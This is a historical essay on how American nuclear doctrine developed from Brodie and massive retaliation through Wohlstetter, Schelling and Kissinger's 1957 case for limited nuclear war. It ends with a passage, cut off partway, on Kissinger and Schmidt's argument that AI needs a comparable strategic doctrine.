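# Early nuclear strategy and Kissinger's 1957 book as a parallel for AI doctrine

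## How did the United States get a nuclear doctrine after 1945?

Early nuclear strategy is a body of argument about what a country could achieve by owning nuclear weapons, written mostly by Americans between 1945 and the early 1960s. In the bestseller *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957), Henry Kissinger, a political scientist who later became US secretary of state, argued that the United States had acquired the weapons without a doctrine for them. Starting in 2021, Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, made much the same complaint about artificial intelligence and called for the kind of thinking that strategists had done in the 1950s. Judging the comparison requires knowing what those strategists worked out, how long it took them, and who paid attention.

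A strategic doctrine is a government's settled account of what its weapons are for, which challenges it will meet with them, and how. It differs from a weapon, such as a long-range bomber, and from a war plan, which might order that bomber to an airfield outside Moscow six hours after war begins. American officers were drafting such plans long before the first fully integrated one in 1960. A doctrine also differs from a slogan, such as "more bang for the buck", a popular summary of 1950s defence policy. A president could have all three and still not know whether a Soviet blockade of Berlin, or an invasion of South Korea, was a reason to drop an atomic bomb. For several years after Hiroshima, the US government had no settled answer to that question.

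### Brodie and the purpose of armed forces

Bernard Brodie, a specialist in sea power, made the first serious attempt to develop a nuclear doctrine. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*, he was a 35-year-old professor at Yale in August 1945, and within days of the Hiroshima news he had put naval theory aside and begun the book that became *The Absolute Weapon*. In its best-known chapter, *Implications for Military Policy*, Brodie (1946) challenged a view then common among the scientists who had built the bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, had called the bomb a weapon of aggression, surprise and terror. If that was right and no defence was coming, armies and navies had little point, and many intelligent people had concluded that only a world government could help.

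Brodie accepted most of the premises. The bomb could cause in a day destruction that had taken years of conventional bombing, and he expected no specific defence against it. But he pointed out that Oppenheimer's statement rested on the unstated assumption that the attacker need not fear retaliation. An attacker who did fear it would know that even the winner would suffer more physical destruction than any defeated nation in history, and no victory would be worth that. Retaliation did not have to be certain to deter an attack. Brodie wrote that "the prediction is more important than the fact", so a good chance of retaliation was enough, or even the attacker's belief that there was a good chance.

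This is deterrence, which means preventing an act by convincing the other side that it would lose more than it gained. The idea was older than the bomb. Wilson (2025), a historian of science at Harvard, traces the noun to an English criminologist of the 1850s who was writing about punishment and thieves. Brodie drew the conclusion for the armed services. He wrote that the American military establishment had until then existed mainly to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

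Brodie advised that the first step in any security programme was to guarantee that the country could retaliate in kind after an attack, so protecting the striking force came before enlarging it. He worried that the whole executive branch, including every successor to the presidency, was in one city. He called the American monopoly "bound to be short-lived". He also saw no public evidence that the military had begun to think in atomic terms. Its big experiment for the summer of 1946 was to set off atomic bombs near some ninety-seven naval vessels. This might show how well dispersed ships survive, but not whether a fleet would be of any use to a country that had lost its cities.

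His argument works best when one nuclear power attacks another. It does not cover how a government should respond to a conventional invasion of a third country, which is where official policy failed.

### The New Look and massive retaliation

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, and President Truman responded by ordering work on the hydrogen bomb, which draws most of its energy from fusion and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima weapon. The United States tested its first such device in November 1952. By 1955 both countries had hydrogen bombs, so an American threat to destroy Soviet cities now also put American cities at risk.

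Dwight Eisenhower, who took office in January 1953, cared as much about the cost of defence as about the weapons. Truman's advisers had been arming towards a moment of greatest danger in the mid-1950s. Eisenhower expected no such peak and wanted a level of spending that the country could keep up for decades. In 1953 the National Security Council's *Restatement of Basic National Security Policy* listed two principal threats to American institutions, the communist world led by the Soviet Union and a serious weakening of the American economy.

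Eisenhower approved its replacement, NSC 162/2, on 30 October 1953, and the paper became the core of his administration's "New Look". NSC 162/2 devoted ten paragraphs to what the country could afford (National Security Council, 1953). The federal deficit had been $9.4 billion in the last fiscal year. Tax cuts worth $5 billion a year were due in January, and a further $3 billion of revenue would lapse in April. The Council reasoned that heavier spending would bring inflation or very high taxes, and that either would weaken the industrial base on which defence depended. So the country should deter Soviet aggression "at the lowest feasible cost", with the emphasis on "the capability of inflicting massive retaliatory damage". Allies would supply most of the ground troops for local wars. If hostilities broke out, the United States would treat nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions".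 The Council ordered that this sentence be kept from the public until it had considered the matter further.

John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, presented a version of the doctrine to the public on 12 January 1954, in a speech to the Council on Foreign Relations in New York. He argued that local defences alone could never contain the land armies of the communist world and needed behind them "the further deterrent of massive retaliatory power". He said the free world should be ready to respond "at places and with means of its own choosing". He was open about wanting "more basic security at less cost".

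The phrase "massive retaliation" does not appear in the speech, but it became the common name for the 1950s US policy of threatening a large nuclear response to aggression, including aggression short of an attack on the United States. This was a doctrine by the definition given above, though a vague one, and people who claim that the United States had none in the mid-1950s must mean that it had a bad one. The weak part was the list of challenges, because it was hard to believe that Washington would destroy Moscow, and accept the loss of New York, over a border war in Asia.

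Before Dulles spoke, the Council had already raised what became the two main criticisms for the rest of the decade, in the top secret NSC 162/2. It predicted that once both sides had plenty of weapons they might reach a stalemate, and that as general war grew more devastating, the threat of it would become "less available as a sanction against local aggression". It also noted that the Soviets might be tempted to attack if they thought a surprise blow could destroy America's capacity to retaliate. By January 1955 Eisenhower had approved a revised policy, under which the country must never have to choose between ignoring a local attack and risking nuclear devastation.

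Critics outside government argued that the United States needed to be able to fight limited wars, meaning wars fought for specific political aims with deliberate restraints on targets, weapons or territory. The recent example was Korea, where American forces had fought for three years without using atomic weapons or bombing China. Kissinger's 1957 book was part of this criticism, as was the idea of "flexible response" that John F. Kennedy later adopted.

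### Why civilians took it over

Most of the people who did this work had never held a military command. Many were at RAND, a research organisation in Santa Monica that the US Air Force had set up after the war and that became an independent non-profit in 1948. Others were at universities. People normally settle arguments about war by drawing on military experience, but nobody had experience of a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. Brodie had already told officers to be ready to dismiss as irrelevant what they had learned fighting Germany and Japan. The remaining questions were about costs, probabilities and what an intelligent opponent would do, and economists and mathematicians were used to handling questions like these.

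Officials were also short of time. Robert Bowie had directed policy planning at the State Department before founding Harvard's Center for International Affairs. According to the historian David Atkinson in the Weatherhead Center for International Affairs' *The Power of Restraint in the “Golden Age” of Arms Control*, Bowie wanted the Center to do the long-range research that policy makers needed but seldom did. Thomas Schelling, an economist whom Bowie recruited, told Atkinson that while at RAND he had found a keen audience for such analysis inside the military.

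The Air Force was not always receptive to strategists' advice. In the early 1950s, Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician by training, led a RAND study on where the Air Force should base its bombers, and found the overseas bases badly exposed to surprise attack. According to a retrospective excerpted by the bookseller AbeBooks, he wrote an article making the point publicly because he was frustrated with the Air Force over this sort of problem.

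### What survives a first strike

*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) has outlasted nearly everything else from the period. Wohlstetter found that almost everyone at the time agreed that two nuclear powers would deter each other more or less automatically, including Kissinger, Churchill and the leaders of both American parties. He thought they were all confusing the weapons a country owns with the weapons it would have left after an attack, and wrote that "to deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it."

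Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate effectively after absorbing a surprise attack. Wohlstetter broke it into six hurdles. A force must be affordable and safe to run through years of peacetime. It must survive the attack. Someone must then decide to retaliate and get the order through. The bombers or missiles must have the range to reach enemy territory, must get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles, and must destroy their targets even if the enemy has dug shelters or evacuated its cities. Retaliation fails if any one hurdle isn't cleared, and the attacker can study all six and choose when to strike.

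An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a country keeps 1,000 bombers on ten airfields. An attacker fires 30 missiles, three at each airfield. Each missile has a 70% chance of wrecking its airfield and every aircraft there. An airfield escapes only if all three missiles fail, which has a 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, chance of happening, so on average 27 bombers survive. Suppose half of any surviving weapons then get over the remaining hurdles.

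| Force (all numbers invented) | Survive, on average | Reach their targets | Chance that nothing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bombers on 10 airfields | 27 | about 14 | 76% |
| 2,000 bombers on 10 airfields | 54 | 27 | 76% |
| 1,000 bombers on 100 airfields | 790 | 395 | none |
| 100 missiles hidden at sea, of which the attacker finds one in ten | 90 | 45 | practically none |

An attacker would care most about the last column. Three times out of four, the attack destroys all ten airfields and there is no retaliation, and doubling the number of bombers doesn't change that. The 100 hidden missiles, a tenth of the original force, are a far better deterrent. Spreading the bombers out looks best of all, but only while the attacker has 30 missiles. With 300, it could again fire three at every field, and the average number of surviving bombers would drop back to 27. Wohlstetter objected to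 dispersal on these grounds, because an extra base costs the defender much more than an extra weapon costs the attacker.

A journalist had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter a Russia with ten thousand missiles, but Wohlstetter put the chance of any one of those bombers surviving, even in a heavily hardened shelter, at about one in a million. The public record suggested that about 4% of the American bomber force was in the air at any moment, not the third that many people believed.

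He was frank about how poor the information was. In 1956 the British physicist P. M. S. Blackett, a Nobel laureate with wartime experience of military analysis, had published a careful book which assumed that a hydrogen bomb was unlikely to fit on an intercontinental missile. It could fit, but that was secret, and Blackett's calculations were wrong because he, as an outsider, did not know it.

A commentator in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* concluded from this that deterrent strength had to be "overwhelming — not marginal". Schelling instead asked what the two sides might do about the problem together.

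### Schelling and the seminars around 1960

If a surprise attack could destroy each side's bombers on the ground, each side has a reason to fire first in a crisis. Each also knows that the other has the same reason, so a false alarm could start a war that neither wanted. If both forces can survive an attack, neither side risks much by waiting. A country can therefore be safer when its enemy's weapons are harder to destroy. Schelling (1960) wrote in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* that the new thinking treated a retaliatory force as something "to be enhanced, not degraded", and that military cooperation with an enemy could improve a country's own position. By the same logic, he held that weapons that could only kill civilians were in one respect better than accurate ones, because they did not tempt either side to strike first.

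Schelling and his colleagues called this approach arms control, by which they meant agreed limits or practices between rivals that make war less likely or less destructive without requiring disarmament. Schelling also argued at a 1960 meeting that an arms race between forces built to strike first may have no limit, since every new weapon on one side is a new target for the other, while a race between retaliatory forces may level off (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Endless Summer*, 2012).

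People often speak of "the Harvard and MIT seminars" as if they were one thing. There were several, with overlapping members:

- Discussion groups on arms limitation met around Boston from about 1958. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who sat on the president's Science Advisory Committee, recalled in his foreword to Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960) that they were badly handicapped by having almost nothing to read.
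- The American Academy of Arts and Sciences ran a project on the technical problems of arms limitation from 1958 to 1962. Its meetings in the summer and fall of 1960 took place at Endicott House, an MIT estate near Boston, as Boyd (2022), in *From the Archives*, records. Those present that summer included Schelling, Wiesner, Morton Halperin, Henry Rowen and the physicists Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf.
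- A closed conference on 20 and 21 May 1960 went over drafts for the special issue of *Daedalus*, the Academy's journal. Wohlstetter attended.
- The Harvard-MIT Joint Arms Control Seminar proper was new in the fall of 1960. Atkinson names McGeorge Bundy, Walt Rostow, Rowen, Carl Kaysen and Abram Chayes as participants.

Atkinson does not list Kissinger in the fall seminar, though the list may well be partial. Kissinger was certainly part of the wider circle, since he was associate director of Bowie's Center, sat on the guest editorial board of the *Daedalus* issue and wrote one of its essays.

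The influence was quick and easy to trace. All five men on Atkinson's list took important posts under Kennedy. Schelling and Halperin tried out chapters of *Strategy and arms control* (1961) on the seminar as they wrote it, and Schelling recalled that the book reached officials within two weeks of the inauguration. Kennedy called the *Daedalus* issue the "Bible" on the subject, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Arms Control, Disarmament and National Security*. The seminar was still going in December 1974, when, according to Burns (1974), in *Professors Predict Strong Likelihood Of a Nuclear War*, five of its faculty members predicted that nuclear war was likely within 25 years unless the superpowers gave up the arms race and backed non-proliferation.

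In an interview for the Harvard Gazette, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), Wilson argues that American strategists first wanted to protect their retaliatory weapons, and that the theory of stability came afterwards, often to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. He disputes both parts of the usual account, that independent scholars discovered the logic of stability and that they then persuaded the government to adopt it. Many of the strategists also represented weapons contractors and other parts of the national security state, which benefited from advice that always included more research on better weapons and ruled out disarmament as utopian.

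The record supports him on the order of events, since Brodie was urging protected retaliation in 1946, well over a decade before Schelling's essay. The members disagreed even about what stability was. According to CISAC's *Disarmament, Arms Control, and Stability*, Wiesner wanted comprehensive controls that would keep correcting the arms race over time, while the strategic analysts were content with a standoff between secure forces. Wilson's criticism does not challenge the first-strike calculations, but it gives reason to doubt that the people who made those calculations were disinterested. They were seldom asked to estimate the cost of the alternative they had ruled out.

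## What did Kissinger argue in 1957, and was he right?

Kissinger came late to these arguments and by his own account knew little about the subject when he started. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he recalled debating nuclear strategy with a Harvard colleague "in the way amateurs do". The colleague sent Kissinger's written comments to *Foreign Affairs*, which published them. Because of the article, Kissinger became director of a study group at the Council on Foreign Relations, where Dulles had given his massive retaliation speech. Gordon Dean, a former head of the Atomic Energy Commission, chaired it. According to the arms control analyst Michael Krepon's 2010 Arms Control Wonk post, *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*, the group's members included McGeorge Bundy, General James Gavin and Paul Nitze, who had run policy planning at the State Department under Truman.

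Kissinger drew on the group's discussions for his book. According to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze believed that Kissinger had published other people's work under his own name. The book became a bestseller, to Kissinger's surprise. Time's *The Cold War & the Small War* reported that senior officials at the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House were debating it.

### From all-out war to graduated force

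Kissinger's argument starts from the destruction an all-out war would cause. The page-by-page digest *Extracts from "Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy"* is the easiest place to follow it. In earlier wars, a country could win by suffering less than its enemy. Once both sides had hydrogen bombs, even the stronger one might take enough damage to wreck its society, so suffering less no longer meant winning. Building more bombs helped little, since a country gains little from being able to destroy the same city twice. Kissinger concluded that governments would fight an all-out war only as a last resort, when national survival was plainly at stake.

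Threatening all-out war may therefore not stop small encroachments, as the National Security Council had already feared in 1953. A rival might back a coup in one country, then close a road to a city in another, then occupy a border province. No single step is worth an all-out war, even if all of them together might be. Kissinger thought the advantage lay with the side that could leave its opponent to decide whether to start one. In his 1956 essay *Force and Diplomacy in the Nuclear Age*, which contains an early version of the argument, he wrote that "it makes all the difference which side has to initiate thermonuclear war." A larger arsenal made the problem worse, because fewer provocations would justify a more terrible response. Relying on this threat also weakened alliances, because European governments saw little point in paying for armies if any war in Europe would be all-out from the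 first day.

The United States therefore needed military options between doing nothing and destroying the Soviet Union. In a limited war, as Kissinger described it, each side tries to make a settlement look better to the other than further fighting. Both hold back because they fear a wider war. The winning side is under the most pressure to hold back, since the loser can threaten to widen the war, and that threat becomes more believable the more the loser stands to lose. A government that wants to keep a war limited has to keep its aims small, even when the war is going well.

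Korea was his main example. Before 1950, American planners had imagined a war beginning with either a surprise attack on the United States or an invasion of Western Europe, but the Korean War began with neither. The United States never used the weapons in Korea that it had built its military plans around. Kissinger thought that those who wanted a bigger effort in Korea and those who wanted to save American strength for Europe made the same mistake of believing that a war could be won only by crushing the enemy. Hardly anyone asked whether the Soviet Union would have risked all-out war to spare its ally a limited defeat. *Living with a Nuclear Iran* (RealClearWorld, 2010) quotes him as calling Korea a war to which "an all-out strategy seemed particularly unsuited".

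On page 201 Kissinger summed up the American problem in five propositions. In paraphrase:

1. The United States must avoid thermonuclear war except as a last resort.
2. A power with thermonuclear weapons is unlikely to surrender unconditionally without using them, and no nation is likely to risk thermonuclear destruction unless it believes its survival is directly threatened.
3. American diplomacy must make clear that the country does not seek unconditional surrender, so that national survival is not at issue in every dispute. It must also leave no doubt that the United States will pursue intermediate objectives and resist any Soviet military move by force.
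4. Diplomacy is sterile without a plausible use of force behind it, so the military must develop a doctrine and a capability for using force by degrees.
5. Limited war is possible only behind the shield of a capability for all-out war, so the retaliatory force must be powerful and well protected enough that no aggressor could see any benefit in all-out war.

None of the five points requires the graduated force to be nuclear, so a reader could accept them all and still reject limited nuclear war, as many readers did.

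### The case for using nuclear weapons

Kissinger made the nuclear argument separately, in the book's sixth chapter. He expected that a purely conventional war between nuclear powers would soon seem unnatural, because each side would have to give up weapons it already had, such as atomic anti-aircraft missiles. He also thought limited nuclear war would suit Americans. Each side's small, self-contained units would move by air and operate in the other's territory, with no fixed front. His model was war at sea, where strong independent ships slowly get the better of an enemy and keep it "constantly off balance", as quoted in History News Network's *Henry Kissinger in the 1950s backed the use of tactical nukes*. Such a war would reward personal initiative, which he believed Soviet society could not teach its soldiers.

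Kissinger did not expect a limited nuclear war to destroy the cities it was fought over. He argued that forces that did not depend on big airfields or factories would give the enemy less reason to bomb them, and that very large weapons would be of little use against scattered troops. The two sides could also cap the size of weapons and spare each other's strategic bomber bases, along with towns above a certain size or beyond a certain distance from the battle area. Kissinger wanted the United States to announce in advance what it meant by limited war, move disarmament talks towards this subject, and keep diplomats in contact with the enemy throughout the fighting.

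Kissinger's tactics do not fit well with the limits he proposed. He described a war without a front, but a rule about distance from the battle area requires both sides to know where that area is.

### "The Need for Doctrine"

The last chapter, "The Need for Doctrine", is about organisation. Kissinger had already written about the subject in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1957. A supplement to the West German weekly *Das Parlament* published a translation of that article in October as *Strategie und Organisation* (1957). He judged a strategic doctrine by whether it gave a pattern of response to the most likely challenges. Without a doctrine, a government has no rational way to choose weapons. Officials presenting the defence budget to Congress did little to relate it to events abroad, and Kissinger thought that comparing numbers of weapons meant little without an idea of the war they were for.

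Kissinger argued that the structure of the armed forces gave officers no reason in their daily work to think about strategy as a whole. The United States divided its services by whether they travelled by land, sea or air, so the Army, Navy and Air Force could each justify preparing for total war. He proposed keeping the services for training and administration and putting the fighting units under two commands, a Strategic Force for all-out war and a Tactical Force for limited war. He also wanted civilian officials and the Joint Chiefs to work together on most questions, because he considered "purely military" advice a fiction.

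Kissinger's main complaint was that American doctrine recognised few stages between total peace and total war.

### What the critics attacked

Nitze had reached the same diagnosis three years earlier. In a private memorandum after Dulles's speech, he pointed out that the United States had a practical monopoly of deliverable atomic bombs in June 1950, and that Stalin had approved the invasion of South Korea anyway. He compared massive retaliation to the policy of a town that cannot afford enough police and settles for being able to burn the whole place down. But his remedy was to meet local aggression by "non-atomic means", which would cost more, but he thought Americans could afford it.

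Nitze's review of the book, published in *The Reporter* in September 1957, concentrated on errors in Kissinger's calculations about nuclear yields. A plan to limit the size of weapons depends on such calculations. The distance at which a bomb knocks down buildings grows roughly with the cube root of its yield, so a bomb eight times as powerful reaches about twice as far and flattens about four times the area. Without getting this right, a planner cannot tell which towns a given limit would save. Kissinger accepted at least one correction. In a footnote citing Nitze's review, Kaufmann (1958) reported in *The Crisis in Military Affairs* that Kissinger said the error was corrected after the first printing.

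William Kaufmann, a political scientist at RAND, had also published a well-known attack on massive retaliation. He objected that Kissinger never assessed what people at home and abroad thought about nuclear weapons. Fallout, weapons tests and the use of the bomb in war were publicly controversial, but Kissinger wrote as though the government could overcome these controversies by "the simple expedient of a firm stand in favor of nuclear armaments". Kaufmann found this most disturbing in the discussion of limited nuclear war. The criticism is damaging because Kissinger's own main charge against American policy was that it separated military questions from political ones.

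The book contains a good example of what Kaufmann meant. In 1955 NATO held an exercise called Carte Blanche, partly to reassure West Germans that tactical nuclear weapons could protect their territory. Kissinger acknowledged that it instead showed how much the power of nuclear weapons inhibits their use. He concluded that a less drastic doctrine was needed, but a West German might have concluded that no doctrine would make it acceptable to fight a nuclear war in West Germany.

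Hans Morgenthau, then probably the leading American scholar of international relations, was more sympathetic. In his review, Morgenthau (1958) approved of the attempt to bring political and military thinking together, but doubted that the conditions for a limited nuclear war would hold. Gyamba (2026), in *How Henry A. Kissinger's Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy Moved Away from History*, sets out the two conditions. First, the fighting would have to take place in large, thinly populated spaces, because otherwise an attack on troops would look the same as an attack on cities. This condition ruled out most of Europe, the place the United States most wanted to defend. Second, political and military leaders on both sides would need an "unfailing" degree of excellence and self-restraint, because war develops a logic of its own.

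Kissinger thought that the United States and the Soviet Union would keep a nuclear war limited because both had an overwhelming interest in avoiding all-out war. Soviet spokesmen said repeatedly that any use of nuclear weapons would lead to all-out war, but he dismissed this as propaganda meant to stop the United States from developing a more usable doctrine. He may have been right about the motive. But a nuclear war stays limited only if both governments keep to the limits, and he had no evidence that the Soviet Union would.

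### Kissinger's second thoughts and flexible response

By 1960 Kissinger was reconsidering. He called his essay in that year's arms control issue of *Daedalus* "Limited War: Conventional or Nuclear? A Reappraisal", and in *The Necessity for Choice* (1961) he gave much more weight to conventional forces. His diagnosis had hardly changed, and The Spectator (1961) quoted him as arguing that every increase in destructiveness made the threat to retaliate less credible. But he now proposed what Walton (1961), in *Realism and Thermonuclear Paranoia*, a review in the Harvard student newspaper, summed up as "finite deterrence" combined with a build-up of local conventional forces. He also raised the question of public support, which Kaufmann had accused him of ignoring, and argued that nobody could know whether Western voters would back such a build-up because nobody had asked them.

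Kissinger remained associated with his earlier position. Time's *Kissinger*, a profile from his first period in the White House, noted that he had backed away from the theory, but that for a time colleagues had called him "Dr. Strangelove, East". Not every strategist moved in the same direction. In the mid-1960s, Brodie argued in *Escalation and the Nuclear Option* that using nuclear weapons on the battlefield was at least as likely to check a war as to expand it. He criticised colleagues who thought the line between conventional and nuclear weapons was the only workable barrier to escalation.

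The Kennedy administration favoured conventional forces. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII* records that Kennedy ordered a revision of basic security policy in February 1961, and that the staff of Paul Nitze, who had joined the administration, led the effort at the Defense Department. Their draft of 19 May emphasised "flexible response", or answering Soviet provocations at first without nuclear weapons. The White House approved and wanted Nitze's staff to consider raising the nuclear threshold further. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, wanted more conventional forces.

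In old age Kissinger told the Academy of Achievement that the view in his book had become "more or less the adopted doctrine". If he meant the case against massive retaliation, he was right, though Nitze, Kaufmann and others had been making it too. The policy that replaced massive retaliation was closer to Nitze's 1954 recommendations than to Kissinger's 1957 ones.

### The war plans

A new doctrine did not by itself produce new war plans. Eisenhower's administration completed the first fully integrated plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP-62), in December 1960. It took effect in the spring of 1961, as Kennedy's officials were drafting flexible response. With enough warning, American forces would have sent more than 3,000 nuclear weapons against about a thousand targets in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. The plan had nothing resembling a limited option, and a president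 could not easily have left out China even if it had taken no part in the war.

When Kissinger became Nixon's national security adviser in 1969, he had a chance to do something about this. Burr's *The Limits of Limited Nuclear War* reconstructs what happened from government records. Days after the inauguration, Nixon and Kissinger heard a briefing on the current plan, which had five options, all huge. By late 1971, a pre-emptive strike on military and urban-industrial targets would have used about 4,200 weapons. Nixon was appalled. Kissinger asked the Pentagon for "smaller packages" that a president could use to signal that all-out war was close.

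Burr's evidence shows that Kissinger pressed for limited nuclear options for years while in office, and that other officials resisted. On nuclear planning, this counts against Gyamba's claim that Kissinger in office moved away from his advocacy of limited war. The Joint Chiefs argued that a small strike would leave most Soviet forces intact and on alert, ready to destroy the American weapons that the main plan relied on. At one meeting Kissinger asked how anyone could rationally decide to kill 80 million people, and whether the Soviets would answer a limited strike with everything they had. R. Jack Smith of the CIA thought they would: "Once nuclear weapons start landing, the response is likely to be irrational."

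A National Security Council study in January 1972 favoured developing limited options but found no "reliable evidence" that Moscow planned to answer a limited strike with a limited one. Kissinger's 1957 book had lacked that evidence too, and fifteen years of intelligence had not supplied it. A 1973 review had some evidence, including Warsaw Pact planning documents, that the Soviets might be developing limited plans of their own, but it could not guarantee that anyone could control escalation. Winston Lord, one of Kissinger's closest advisers, complained that the proposals came "very close to regarding the use of nuclear weapons as routine". Kissinger called it a good paper and carried on. In a memorandum to Nixon, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Too Mild a Nuclear Option*, he called the idea of winning an unlimited nuclear exchange "increasingly irrational".

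Nixon signed a directive ordering limited options in January 1974. It became known as the Schlesinger doctrine, after the defence secretary who announced it. According to the OSD Historical Office, European allies and the Pentagon bureaucracy resisted it. By mid-1975 Kissinger was telling arms control experts that he had been asking for a war plan for years and "they can't do it". The revised plan of early 1976 still consisted mainly of large strikes. Truly small options, of 2 to 120 weapons, came later.

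This bears out Kissinger's last chapter better than his sixth. In the last chapter he warned that a doctrine would have little effect unless the people in the organisation had their own reasons to think about it, and the military planners had none. But some of the resistance was more than bureaucratic inertia. The critics' main question was how the other side would respond, which was a good question that nobody could answer. Able people had repeatedly tried and failed to devise a workable strategy for fighting a nuclear war. *Caspar Weinberger*, a review of Lawrence Freedman's history of nuclear strategy in The New York Review of Books, judged that the lack of one was "not the result of inattention or stupidity".

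In 2007 Kissinger joined three other former officials in calling, in the *Wall Street Journal*, for a world free of nuclear weapons. As Gyamba summarises the article, deterrence had worked in the Cold War because the superpowers were rational states with populations and territory to lose, while terrorist networks had no such reason to fear retaliation. This was very different from planning nuclear battles, but the four argued that the world had changed and left open whether limited nuclear war had ever been a sound idea.

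### Did the doctrine keep the peace?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Among the strategists' ideas, Kissinger's proposal for limited nuclear war has the weakest claim to credit for this. The United States did not have truly small strategic options until about two decades after his book, when the worst crises over Berlin and Cuba had passed. Nobody has tested his rules for limiting a nuclear war in a real one.

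The case for second-strike capability is better, since it removes the reason to attack first. But the effect of any particular doctrine is hard to find in the historical record. American policy went from massive retaliation to flexible response, then to an emphasis on assured destruction, then to limited options, and the superpowers stayed at peace with each other throughout. The political scientist Robert Jervis had a simpler explanation. In his 1989 book, as quoted by Kirkus Reviews, he wrote that restraint comes from "the prospect of fighting the war rather than the possibility of losing it". If he was right, leaders who understood what nuclear weapons do would have been cautious under almost any doctrine.

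Even that does not explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea, when the Soviet Union had little ability to retaliate against it. Part of the reason may have been public feeling against nuclear weapons, which Kaufmann accused Kissinger of ignoring.

Luck also played a part. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons. Some American officials, unaware of this, wanted to invade. An invasion could well have started a limited nuclear war before the two sides had agreed on any limits. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, the kind of graduated, non-nuclear step that critics of massive retaliation had been asking for since 1954. Those critics can claim some credit for that choice, though the United States would have had plenty of ships near Cuba under any doctrine.

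## What do Kissinger and Schmidt say AI lacks, and is it still missing?

Kissinger came to artificial intelligence, as he had to nuclear weapons, without knowing the subject. At a conference in 2016 he was trying to skip a lecture on AI when Schmidt, whom he did not know well, stood in the doorway and urged him to go back in. The two began meeting regularly with Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist at MIT, and in 2021, when Kissinger was 98, the three published *The Age of AI*. In the book's chapter on security, and in later talks and articles, Kissinger and Schmidt argued that AI today lacks a strategic doctrine, as nuclear weapons did in their early years.

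### What the book proposes

Most of *The Age of AI* is about how people will think once machines reach conclusions nobody can explain, but its security chapter is about rivals who cannot judge each other's strength. Gardels, in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, quotes the authors asking, "At what point does superiority cease to be meaningful in terms of performance?" They had no answer, and most of their proposals are about what governments should do in the meantime.

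They wanted the leaders of rival countries to talk regularly, and the leading AI powers to compare their doctrines so that they would know each other's motives and red lines. They said countries with nuclear weapons should check whether a cyberattack could corrupt their warning and command systems. They also wanted the major AI powers to keep the technology from anyone who wants it for "unacceptably destructive purposes", by threatening force if necessary. Governments, they said, should agree on ways to give leaders more time to decide in a crisis, and a human should bear final responsibility for using advanced weapons.

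Kissinger and Schmidt accepted that many defences will have to run automatically, because attacks will come faster than people can react. This is compatible with human control only if governments treat reversible actions differently from irreversible ones. Suppose software detects an intruder in the computers that run an electricity grid. It could disconnect those computers in a fraction of a second, and an engineer could reconnect them if the alarm was false. If the same software launched a counterattack on the country it suspected, nobody could undo it. Kissinger and Schmidt's rule is that AI must not take irreversible actions with strategic consequences faster than people can decide on them.

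The proposal to compare doctrines assumes that each side has one.

### The comparison with the 1950s

Kissinger and Schmidt compared AI with nuclear weapons most directly on 20 December 2021, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology*. Kissinger recalled a time when academics still felt they were part of the process of government, and seminars at Harvard, MIT and Caltech produced concepts that later went into arms control. He said of AI, "There's nothing like that now internally in this country to analyze this". He added that the United States and China had not even begun to discuss what restraints might be possible.

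Schmidt went further and told the audience that people were safe because Kissinger and his colleagues had developed their doctrines in the 1950s. He said they had done so only after Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the first Soviet test, and he wanted the conversation about AI to happen "before we do something really bad to each other". His chronology is imprecise, since Brodie had written down the central idea three years before the Soviet test, but he is right that nobody had it before Hiroshima in a form that governments could use.

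After Schmidt answered a question about whether the United States would fall behind, Kissinger repeated a complaint from his 1957 book. "A mere technological edge is not in itself decisive", he said, if a country can't explain to itself what the edge is for. He also saw a problem that Schmidt had not mentioned. In talks, a government that warns its rival about a danger may teach the rival something it had not thought of.

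In May 2023, three weeks before his hundredth birthday, Kissinger told CBS that he was trying to call attention to the importance of AI, as he had done for nuclear weapons. He added, according to Bove (2023) in *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers*, that in earlier arms races "you could develop plausible theories about how you might prevail", while AI was "a totally new problem intellectually". He thus expected the work of the 1950s to be an example of how to think about a weapon, but did not expect its conclusions to apply to AI. His own 1957 theory of how to prevail, limited nuclear war, was the part of his book that fared worst.

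In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (October 2023), Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison asked whether AI might let small groups make viruses that kill on a scale once possible only for great powers, and whether it might erode nuclear deterrence. Kissinger died the following month. His last book, *Genesis*, written with Schmidt and the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, came out in November 2024. According to Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024), the book argues that Washington now needs a negotiating process with Beijing like the one it kept up with Moscow.

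Schmidt said "We do not have a theory of deterrence going forward" at an event held by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on reducing nuclear and biological risks, according to Jaworek, its director of nuclear policy. He suggested starting with a "no-surprise" treaty, under which countries would not test certain systems in secret, because a rival that detected a secret test might react to it.

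### The argument in steps

Neither man set the argument out formally. Put together from their statements, it runs roughly like this:

1. When a technology changes what states can do to one another, governments need a settled idea of what it is for. Without one they may misread each other and drift into a war that nobody chose.
2. With nuclear weapons, scholars and officials worked out such ideas over years of study, and the ideas later gave rivals something to negotiate about.
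3. They started only after the bomb had destroyed two cities.
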